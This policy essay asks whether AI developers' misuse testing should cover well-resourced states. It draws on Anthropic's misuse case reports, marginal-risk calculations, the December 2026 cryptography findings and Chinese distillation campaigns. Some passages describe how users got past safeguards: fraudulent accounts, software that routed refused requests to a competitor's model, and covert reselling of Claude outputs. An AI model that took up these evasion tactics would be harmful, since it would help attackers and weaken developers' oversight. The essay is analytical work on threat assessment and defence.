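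Some users combine a hosted model with one they run themselves. Anthropic banned a China-based defence researcher who had used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare. The researcher, who had apparent links to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, also ran a separate model on an internal network and connected the software to it. At one point the software's default scenario contained twelve targets in Taiwan.

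A user may choose a foreign model because it is better at programming or because they are used to it. A provincial contractor may also have no access to the best models that the state could build or order a company to build. A state consists of many offices and suppliers with different budgets, and the office that opens an account is not necessarily the most capable one.

A developer therefore can't assume that people working for a government with strong models will avoid using the developer's models. Investigators keep finding such people using commercial models, although this doesn't show whether they gain much from it.

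### Few cases on the strongest models

Nearly all of the misuse cases Anthropic has published involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse it found of its more capable Fable and Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation.

Anthropic credits its safeguards for part of this, and one of its biology cases supports that explanation. A researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models, because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. But there are other explanations. Anthropic did not release the first Mythos model until April 2026, so people had less time to misuse it and investigators had less time to notice, and access to Mythos is restricted. Many attackers may also have found that a cheaper model was good enough.

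Attackers have shown interest despite the shortage of cases. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

Recorded cases of misuse mostly involve weaker models or different safeguards, so they are an incomplete guide for a developer about to release its strongest model yet. If the new model has an ability its predecessors lacked, the people who would want that ability may not appear in any earlier case.

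### What the record leaves out

Investigators can describe only the misuse they detect. They cannot see conversations with an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately, and they may see only part of an operation that uses several models. Anthropic found one platform for life scientists that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Its developer tested the software to make sure that such requests never reached Claude. As that kind of routing improves, a company's records will contain fewer of the requests it most wants to see. A fall in detected misuse could then mean either that safeguards had deterred attackers or that attackers had learned to avoid detection.

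Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. That is sensible for a public warning, but it means the cases can't be used to estimate how common each type of attacker is. Even if three of the four hacking cases in the table involve groups, we can't conclude that three quarters of hackers work in groups. Companies may also have commercial reasons for their choices. Reports about foreign attackers can support a company's case for restricting access or show off its security team, while a company might be less willing to publish a case that revealed an embarrassing failure. Anthropic does include several failures, such as an operator who regained access within days of a ban.

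Attribution is often uncertain. VPNs hide locations, and a stolen key makes an attacker's activity look like the key owner's. Anthropic has also found that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. The Changsha group is especially hard to classify. It collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence and scanned foreign governments' networks, but it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. The members could have been contractors, students building a portfolio, or both. Whether a developer counts them as state actors or criminals changes its picture of who misuses its models.

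Finally, the fact that criminals use a model doesn't prove that it makes them more effective. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out that AI companies had reported criminals using their models for phishing, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Writing the emails may never have been the hard part. They conclude that tests of a model's ability can't measure risk by themselves.

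Their example concerns much weaker models than today's, and some recent figures look more worrying. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI could well have caused part of the increase. But the count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and defenders may also have become better at noticing attacks.

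Anthropic's claim that a campaign would previously have needed a team is an expert judgement, because a case study has no control group. The judgement is most convincing when there is a record of the attacker's earlier work, as there is for the ShinyHunters collective. The lone hacktivist's earlier ability is unclear, so the gain from Claude could have been enormous or fairly modest.

### Why past cases are a better guide in cyber than in biology

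Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the highest-risk attackers stood out for how well they orchestrated AI rather than for their technical skill. About two thirds of the accounts had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The accounts are not a random sample of attackers, which is a bigger limitation than the number of accounts, but a developer can still look for recurring types of attacker among them and design tests around those types.

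Cyberattacks also leave evidence outside the AI company. Victims notice missing data, and security firms recover attack code. In July 2026, for instance, Microsoft described how the Russian group had reached people through hotel networks. When two organisations describe the same activity using different evidence, a developer can be more confident about who the attackers were and whether they succeeded.

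Anthropic published five biology cases in its September report. It knew of no company that had previously shared such evidence about biological weapons. All five cases involved working scientists, several with links to military or state-supported research. Their topics included chikungunya virus, bird flu, relatives of smallpox, venoms and toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, since the same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers.

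Most of Claude's help was far removed from making a weapon. Anthropic judged its help to the bird flu researcher to be limited and largely clerical. In another case, the more capable Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, which must have saved the applicant considerable time. Nobody outside the laboratories can easily tell what experiments followed.

None of the five was a novice, though many safety policies put novices first. This doesn't justify dropping tests for novices, because the cases partly reflect where Anthropic looked. It found several of these users while enforcing its ban on access from certain countries, and it later searched specifically for activity linked to adversarial state institutions. That kind of search finds scientists, and in 30 days of activity it turned up roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

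The cases do show a weakness in planning only for novices. Anthropic had designed its biology filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, but the people in these cases were specialists working on new compounds. The filter let most of their venom and toxin work through, as intended. Anthropic now thinks filters can't separate good from bad purposes in such work, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

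Five ambiguous cases are not enough to estimate how often someone will attempt a biological attack, and a record of no attacks would not be much more informative. Suppose AI-assisted biological attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ), which falls to 5% only when λ is about 1. Three years without an attack would therefore be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of almost one a year. If a single attack could kill thousands of people, a developer could not wait for enough cases to narrow the estimate.

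Most cyberattacks do limited damage, so developers can learn from each one and correct which attackers they test for before the next release. They can rely on this less for the most destructive attacks, such as one that shuts down a power grid for weeks, because a single one can do so much harm. Such attacks are also rare, and developers would learn little about who might attempt one from a thousand cases of customer data theft.

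## Should well-resourced states be left out because they can build comparable systems?

For the rarest and worst harms, developers have to rely partly on argument to choose which threat actors to test for. The strongest possible attackers are top-tier states, meaning those able to build a model near the frontier. One argument for leaving them out is that such a state could use its own comparable system, so a developer's release would change little.

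None of the developers' policies discussed earlier makes this argument explicitly. A reconstruction of it has five steps:

1. The state can build a system about as capable as the released model for the harm in question.
2. It would have that system by the time it wanted to do the harm.
3. The people carrying out the attack could use that system as freely and as heavily as the released model.
4. The state is therefore equally likely to succeed with or without the release, so the release adds no risk from this state.
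5. The developer can leave the state out of its misuse evaluations.

Parts of the argument have been published. The closest version is in the gpt-oss study, where Wallace and colleagues assume, without defending the assumption, that the attacker couldn't train such a model from scratch. OpenAI applied similar reasoning about comparable systems to the public as a whole when it judged the same release unlikely to advance biological capabilities much, because other open models already scored at or near its level.

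Other authors make a similar argument that doesn't depend on the attacker having a rival AI model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, suggest that sophisticated attackers might find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to invest in drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. They limit this to AI systems that don't significantly exceed human ability, and they make an exception for systems that allow dangerous automation at scale. Zhang similarly expects people with deep expertise to need only marginal help from AI. Both arguments depend on the attacker's existing skill, which a sufficiently good model could surpass. But a state with an equally good model could get the same help from its own model, however good that help is.

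The steps about timing and use are entirely reconstructed, but the argument fails without them. Being able to finish a model in two years does not give a state one it can use today, and its weapons scientists get no help from a model that its AI laboratory keeps to itself.

The last step doesn't follow even if the others hold. Before a developer can call two systems comparable for some harm, someone has to measure how the released model could contribute to that harm, including in ways that only a state could use. A developer could reasonably use the argument to interpret such a test, but using it to justify never running one would be circular.

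### Working out the added risk

Applied to one actor, the rough formula for marginal risk given earlier multiplies the expected number of attempts a year (a) by the difference the release makes to the chance of success, and then by the harm:

added risk = a × (p₁ − p₀) × H

If the state has a fully comparable system, p₁ equals p₀ and the answer is zero, however large the other inputs are.

The numbers below are invented and concern a biological attack.

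| Actor | Expected attempts a year | Success without the release | Success with it | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million people with basic technical training | 2 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| One mid-level state programme | 0.01 | 20% | 50% | 1 million | 3,000 |
| One top-tier state whose own model is just as good | 0.005 | 90% | 90% | 10 million | 0 |
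| The same state if its own model is somewhat worse | 0.005 | 85% | 90% | 10 million | 2,500 |

The result for novices depends mostly on how many try. Almost every attempt fails, even with the model, and the total is large only because two people try each year. If one person in fifty million tried each year, instead of one in five million, the added deaths would fall from 2,000 to 200.

The mid-level programme matters because the model raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points. The programme has laboratories and trained staff but lacks some skills that the model supplies. If it already had those skills and gained only one point, it would add 100 deaths a year instead of 3,000.

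The top-tier state's contribution depends on whether the difference is really zero. A tester could easily miss a gap of five points, but the harm is so large that this gap would put the state ahead of the novices. If there is any gap, the contribution also depends heavily on how likely the state is to attempt an attack. If the state were ten times less likely to attack, its contribution would drop to 250 deaths.

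Cyberattacks are attempted far more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a top-tier state runs a hundred operations a year, each success does $50 million of damage, and a model raises the success rate from 60% to 62%. Releasing the model would then add $100 million of expected damage a year, through an improvement that hardly any evaluation could detect.

GovAI has estimated the risk from lone attackers and groups of up to five people, which gives some sense of how much risk a state would have to add to matter as much. It considers a future AI system that helps people plan attacks and raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise an influenza-like virus from 1% to 11%. That would raise the number of capable people from 200,000 to roughly 2.2 million, out of about 20 million such graduates. GovAI also assumes that the graduates would become twice as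 likely to try. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, though its 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%.

A state programme would add about as much risk if it had a 3% chance each year of attempting to start a similar epidemic and the model raised its chance of success by 30 percentage points. That 3% seems high for any one government but less implausible for several together, especially if accidents count. GovAI left state programmes for separate analysis and says its result is better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

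### Which states could have a comparable system?

Very few states could build comparable systems. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei described China as second only to the United States in AI capabilities. The list of countries with weapons programmes is different and longer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, notes that the US State Department has concerns about possible biological weapons capabilities in North Korea, Iran, Russia and China, though CNAS itself considers large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term. Of these four, only China has companies building models near the frontier, so the argument that states can build their own systems gives developers no reason to ignore the other three.

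Past biological weapons programmes also varied widely in cost. According to GovAI, South Africa spent an estimated $30 million, Iraq $80 million, the United States $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. A government that could afford only a programme the size of South Africa's or Iraq's could not realistically also build a frontier model, but it could afford a subscription to one.

A model may help these middle-sized programmes most. According to CSIS, a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog suggests that AI could lower technical barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. A model might help with decisions about centrifuges, simulations or procurement. It can't supply enriched uranium, so an individual would gain almost nothing from the same advice.

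A country that could build a comparable system may not have done so. Its government would still need to assemble the chips and researchers, or take over a company that had them, and then give its weapons scientists access. People working for a strong AI power don't necessarily use its best model, as the provincial contractors caught using ChatGPT show. A release can also save a state the cost of building a system, and a government unwilling to pay that cost may be tempted by a cheap subscription.

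### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Zhang notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, repeated the figure. Leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese, so the figure is also a rough estimate of how far leading Chinese models trail American ones.

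On some tests the lag is much shorter. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, outscored OpenAI's four-month-old GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning benchmarks and matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been out for only a few weeks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had the best results of any model on some search and browsing tasks when it was released in January 2026. But a model can match its rivals in mathematics and still be months behind in virology or hacking, so an average lag is weak evidence of whether it is comparable for a particular harm.

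Another problem is that public estimates compare publicly available models, whereas the argument depends on the best model a government could use in private. A Chinese company might have an unreleased model that is better than anything it has released, which would shrink a released American model's lead. Outsiders can't measure this, so a developer that relies on the argument is partly guessing.

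The published lag also matters for states that can't build a frontier model. They would still have the best open-weight model without the new release, so the release should be compared with that model rather than with having no AI. Releasing a closed model might give a mid-level programme the equivalent of six to twelve months of AI progress. That advantage could be small if progress in the relevant field has been slow, or decisive if the new model is the first that can solve the programme's hardest problem.

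A few months' delay matters more for some attacks than for others. A biological programme that has run for ten years and has no deadline may lose little by waiting nine months for its own country's model. A hacking unit that had a model nine months earlier could use it to find software flaws before defenders had similar help, break into networks, and keep its access long after the lead had disappeared.

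The advantage also lasts beyond nine months if companies keep releasing better models. A state that stays nine months behind can always do better with the latest release than with its own system, so successive releases could keep it permanently nine months ahead of where it would otherwise be. The advantage ends only if the state catches up, the releases stop improving in the relevant field, or the developer keeps the state's operators out.

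### Adding speed to skill

An expert who learns nothing from a model may still work much faster with it. In one of Anthropic's tests of intelligence analysis, a typical sample contained about 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its complete assessment in about 11 minutes, around fourteen times as fast as the analyst could read the sample. An agency can also run many copies of the model at once.

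This is a good reply to the argument that states can be left out because they already employ experts. It is a weaker reply to the comparable-system argument, because a state with an equally good model would get the same increase in speed from its own copies, unless it lacked the computing power to run enough of them. A hosted model runs in the developer's data centres, so a state short of chips could gain a great deal from a foreign model no more capable than its own.

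Speed and scale can also increase the harm without changing the chance of success. The formula doesn't capture this because it uses a single figure for H. In the example of the top-tier state with an equally good model, the chance of success was 90% with or without the release. If extra computing from the release let the state cause 11 million deaths instead of 10 million, the release would add 4,500 expected deaths a year, whereas the calculation in the table gives zero.

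Large laboratories are also better at using advice that is usually wrong. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI models trained on genetic data to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A success rate of about 5% is enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs, but of little use to someone who can make only one attempt. So a developer that tests a few of a model's designs might dismiss them as unreliable, even though a state's scientists could use them successfully.

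Most known state use of language models so far has been to save time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finds that attackers use the models to speed up their work and rarely for novel attacks. This fits the idea that capable states gain relatively little, though the reports cover only attackers the companies caught.

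### The cryptography findings of December 2026

An announcement in December 2026 suggests that models may now find things that even leading states didn't know. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

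The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't identify the algorithms. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses had always existed and didn't affect the newest US standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

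Governments have employed outstanding mathematicians as codebreakers for decades. If the weaknesses were new to them, those experts had not found what the model found, and developers can't assume that a state's existing skill makes a release harmless. States would probably also be among the attackers with the most to gain. A beginner who learned how to weaken a common form of encryption would have few messages to read, whereas an intelligence agency can intercept communications and may have years of them stored.

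Nobody outside the agencies can rule out that some state already knew of the weakness. An agency that had found it would have good reason to keep it secret, so silence is very weak evidence of ignorance. Whitehouse works for the part of the British state that defends networks, and colleagues who attack them may know things he doesn't. The NSA's urgent advice doesn't show whether it already knew, because an agency would give such advice if it had just been surprised, or if it had known for years and now feared that others would find out.

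The case also supports part of the comparable-system argument. Two companies with models of roughly similar strength independently found weaknesses, although they haven't disclosed whether these were the same ones. A state with an equally strong model could presumably find such weaknesses too. The companies hint at this worry when they point out that laboratories outside the United States also do AI research.

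The argument for leaving well-resourced states out is weakest on timing. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, which could take nearly seven months from the announcement. That is about as long as the lower estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models. If a state is six months to a year behind, releasing a model with this ability today could let it find the weaknesses while most of the internet is still exposed. If developers held the ability back for that long, the state might not find the weaknesses until after the most important systems had moved.

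The companies say they test cryptographic ability before release partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. A developer that planned only for novices would have less reason to run such a test, since few novices could exploit the result. The test is useful even if the developer doesn't know whether a particular state has a comparable system.

### Are states deterred?

Some reasons for leaving states out have nothing to do with their AI models. The most common is that governments don't want to carry out such attacks or fear the consequences. CNAS thinks states are unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. A contagious pathogen may well spread back to the country that released it.

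In the formula, this is a claim that a is small. It applies to a state with no AI model as well as to one with an excellent model. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by Zhang, used a related idea when it directed attention to capable threat actors "not bound by a credible governance regime", a criterion that would presumably exclude some governments and include others.

But treaties and the drawbacks of the weapons haven't always restrained governments. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A state may also cause an epidemic without deciding to attack anyone. GovAI's list of routes to harm includes accidents, such as the Soviet Union's 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and threats to use a weapon that is never used. A model that helped a government expand its programme could increase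 both risks even if deterrence prevented every attack.

A model might also weaken states' reasons for restraint. In the essay quoted by Axios, Amodei worries that advances in biology, increasingly driven by AI, could make attacks more selective, for instance by targeting people of a particular ancestry. If that became possible, the imprecision that CNAS cites would restrain states less. Deterrence also depends on the risk of getting caught, and Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could make secret nuclear work harder to detect. A developer that assumes its model won't change the chance of an attempt could therefore overlook the model's most serious effect.

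Cyberattacks can be frequent even when attackers fear retaliation. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about tampering with AI systems so that they secretly serve someone else, notes that governments caught hacking American companies face diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. It still ranks nation-states as the threat actor most likely to tamper with AI systems this way. Deterrence can therefore justify giving some attacks by some states a lower priority, but it is a poor reason to exclude states altogether.

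### Can developers imitate or stop a state?

Another reason to exclude well-resourced states is that evaluators may be unable to test what such states could do with a model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a nation-state's money and expertise. Evaluators also can't be sure what they should try to match, because the details of a state's abilities are classified.

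Better tools can greatly improve a model's test results. Barnett and Thiergart cite an early test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of software flaw. With a new set of tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. A state's engineers might make a similar improvement that the developer never thought of.

A developer can't use its own tests to show that a model is safe in a state's hands, but the tests can still reveal danger. Without imitating a whole government, it could check whether the model proposes attacks that the developer's specialists hadn't thought of, or solves problems that published research hasn't. If the model does neither, the developer should report only that it found no such help, since a state might still find some.

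Safeguards may not keep a determined state out, and state-linked users have already gained access to commercial models. Monitoring can still shorten their access, and limits on computing can stop them from using a hosted model at scale. The developer can also delay the release or remove a particular ability, which affects even users who are skilled at evading filters. If anything, developers should look for state-level dangers before release because states are hard to stop afterward.

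### Should governments do the judging?

Governments may be better placed than companies to assess what a rival state could do with a model. They have intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, and a developer without it may badly misjudge what those programmes lack. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, agree that AI companies lack the classified information they need, but add that governments do not fully understand the models and do not have the companies' records of suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearances can see both sides' information.

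CSIS similarly recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. The government could then supply information that a company can't, such as an estimate of which problems are holding a foreign programme back.

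The cryptography findings show how developers and governments might divide the work. The companies tested their models and found the weaknesses, then consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. The government couldn't have assessed weaknesses that the companies hadn't looked for. If developers left states out of their tests because they expected governments to handle those threats, governments might have no findings to act on.

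Governments also have their own interests. An agency that learns of a new way to break into foreign networks might prefer to use it rather than warn everyone, and is unlikely to count its own operations as misuse. A developer that leaves the judgement entirely to a government would be relying on one state to assess the dangers posed by others.

### The complaint about lone attackers

Hersman and Nelson argue that AI safety work concentrates so much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" that it leaves threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. They also say that companies give too little attention to chemical weapons, explosives and germs that don't spread from person to person, all of which involve different technical steps from a pandemic virus.

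The complaint is reasonably accurate for the biological trials described earlier. Even the trials that included PhD-level biologists did not test anything comparable to a government programme with its own laboratories.

Defenders of the usual focus can reply that novices are far more numerous and have more to gain. Amodei, quoted in Gizmodo, fears that AI could give a "disturbed loner" without discipline or skill the abilities of a PhD virologist. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the combined risk from millions of people over a few years is serious. GovAI chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make more of a difference to them. Harvard's Belfer Center also considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate danger. Over the long term, however, it thinks using AI to design pathogens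 would have the gravest consequences, and that kind of help is more useful to people with laboratories.

The argument from numbers depends heavily on how many people would try. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, says the subject has a long history of hype. In 2003, for example, a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using weapons of mass destruction on large numbers of American civilians, but no such attack followed. Past failures may reflect a lack of skill that AI could supply, so they don't show that the risk will stay low. But they make it hard to justify estimating a high risk from novices while dismissing states because state attacks are rare, since both kinds of attack have almost no precedent.

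Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, worries instead that competition between great powers is distracting people from terrorists and other non-state attackers. He and the critics of the lone-attacker focus could both be right, because governments may focus mostly on rival states while AI companies test mostly for misuse by novices.

Widening the range of attackers that developers test for could also burden legitimate users. Professional scientists ask many of the same questions as a state's weapons researchers, so a filter strict enough to hinder those researchers would also obstruct much useful work. Ben_N (2026) argues in the forum post *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* that broad limits on access would make society less resilient and concentrate power in fewer hands. Ben_N cites a case in which the US government used export controls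 to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had to restrict access for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users weren't US persons.

States' ability to build comparable systems is a strong reason not to block everything that might help them, but a much weaker reason not to test for such help. A test doesn't prevent anyone from using the model. It mainly takes up the time of scarce specialists, who might otherwise be testing whether the model helps novices. Ben_N opposes broad restrictions but still names state programmes among the most worrying attackers in the near term, along with compromised insiders and small teams that have laboratory access. If a test found help that mainly a state could use, the developer could warn the government, delay the release or restrict one narrow ability, without changing most biologists' access.

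## Does extracting capabilities from released models defeat the case for leaving states out?

The argument for leaving top-tier states out depends on what they could build if the developer never released its model. But once a model is on sale, laboratories in other countries can use it to improve their own, mostly by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). In 2026, American companies and government agencies accused several Chinese AI companies of doing this on an enormous scale. If the accusations are true, earlier releases may have helped produce the strong alternative models that are supposed to make a new release harmless.

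### How distillation works

Distillation involves a stronger model, called the teacher, and a weaker one, called the student. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe the usual procedure for language models. Someone collects a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. They then train the student on these pairs, adjusting its parameters to make the teacher's answers more likely. In symbols, the training reduces

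L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, and p is the probability that a student with parameters θ would produce that answer. If the training goes well, the student also improves on prompts that weren't in the set.

A student model learns more from worked solutions than from bare answers, because a worked solution shows how to break the problem down. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference by training an open-weight model with three billion parameters on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from small versions of GPT and Gemini. On school-level word problems, the student scored under 1% before training, about 3% after training on questions and final answers, and 52–55% after training on worked solutions. On a harder set of mathematics problems, it scored 1%, 11% and 12–16%. The worked solutions added about fifty points on the easy problems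 and at most five on the hard ones. The student may have been too small to learn more, so a large company training a larger model could do much better.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models, and companies generally accept this if the researchers aren't building a competing product. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* gives other accepted uses, such as making models that run on a phone or specialise in one scientific field. Because the same requests can serve a permitted project or a forbidden one, it is hard to recognise forbidden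 distillation from a single exchange.

### What limits an outsider

A developer distilling its own model can generate as much training data as it likes and look at the teacher's internal workings, but an outsider can do neither. Libon and colleagues describe the outsider's position in terms of the total number of requests they can make, the number of different prompts they have, and what the interface lets them send and see.

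Someone with a million requests but only 100,000 good prompts could send each prompt ten times and keep the best answers. If they had more good prompts than requests, they would have to choose which prompts to send. Good prompts can be scarcer than requests because varied, difficult tasks take effort to write. The interface also limits what can be extracted, because OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and many providers no longer reveal the probability that a model gives to each possible next word.

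Libon and colleagues treat the outsider's own computing as free, which is convenient for comparing defences but unrealistic for a country that struggles to buy advanced chips. The Frontier Model Forum notes that computing partly determines how capable the student model becomes. Toner also points out that distillation can't reproduce a whole model. It can speed up or replace some stages of development, especially creating training data, but a company still has to train its own model.

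Distillation therefore most helps countries that already have strong AI companies, the same few states that the comparable-system argument would exclude. A poorer state can't reach the frontier through distillation, but it can download distilled models if someone else publishes them.

### The campaigns of 2026

In a February memo to the US House select committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes an allegation that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to those employees getting round its access restrictions.

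Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September it described further campaigns, bringing the number of companies it had accused to seven.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | What Anthropic says the company sought |
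|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Coding and use of tools over many steps |
| Alibaba | Not mentioned | Over 151 million from May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
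| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not mentioned | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning and, in a separate campaign, hacking |
| Xiaomi | Not mentioned | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding, and judging the quality of answers |
| SenseTime | Not mentioned | No figure | Users' exchanges with Claude, bought from data vendors |

The September figures cover different periods, so they don't show which company was most active overall. Even for one company, the count can change quickly. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told senators about nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba since April. The September figure for Alibaba is more than five times as large, though it covers a partly different period.

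Money was probably not much of an obstacle for a large company or a government. If answers averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost about $800,000 and 151 million about $7.6 million, excluding the cost of input tokens.

A distiller can target a new model soon after its release. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

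Moonshot and DeepSeek went further, according to Anthropic, by secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot returned Claude's replies as though they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person and thought they were using a Chinese model.

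US agencies made similar accusations in September. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

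### How the accused and the sceptics replied

According to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, the Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied such accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba did not respond in June to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation.

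Tian is right that distillation is widely used in the industry, but that doesn't rebut the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Fudan University's AI governance centre made a more political argument, that Washington has used distillation to unite Congress and the administration behind a common agenda. This could be true even if every campaign took place as described.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes commentators who were unsympathetic to Anthropic because it had itself been accused of overreaching when it collected data, for instance in a case over scraping Reddit. This charge of hypocrisy has little to do with whether a state gained dangerous abilities.

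A better reason for caution is that Anthropic sells a competing product, supports tighter controls on chip exports to China and holds most of the evidence. OpenAI, Google and the US agencies have given similar accounts, which makes it hard to doubt that the campaigns happened. But a count of exchanges measures how much the extracting companies tried to take, and outsiders can't work out from it how much ability those companies gained.

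### A baseline that depends on the release

The comparable-system argument assumes that the state's own system would be the same whether or not the developer released its model. That assumption is false if the state, or a company it can direct, extracts capabilities from the released model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would reach a certain hacking ability in 12 months on its own, or in 5 months if it could distil the new model. Suppose also that the developer stops the state's hackers from using the model directly.

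| Time after the release date | State's own system if the developer withholds the model | State's own system if the developer releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 5 | Lacks the ability | Lacks the ability |
| Months 5 to 12 | Lacks the ability | Has the ability |
| After month 12 | Has the ability | Has the ability |

A developer's forecast that the state will have a comparable system in five months already includes the effect of the release. Without the release, the state would need twelve months, so the release gives it the ability for seven extra months. A developer who overlooks this might wrongly conclude that the release can't matter after the fifth month. If the state's hackers could also use the released model directly from the first day, they would gain all twelve months.

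In the earlier example of a state running a hundred hacking operations a year, a model added $100 million of expected damage a year. Seven months of that would come to about $58 million.

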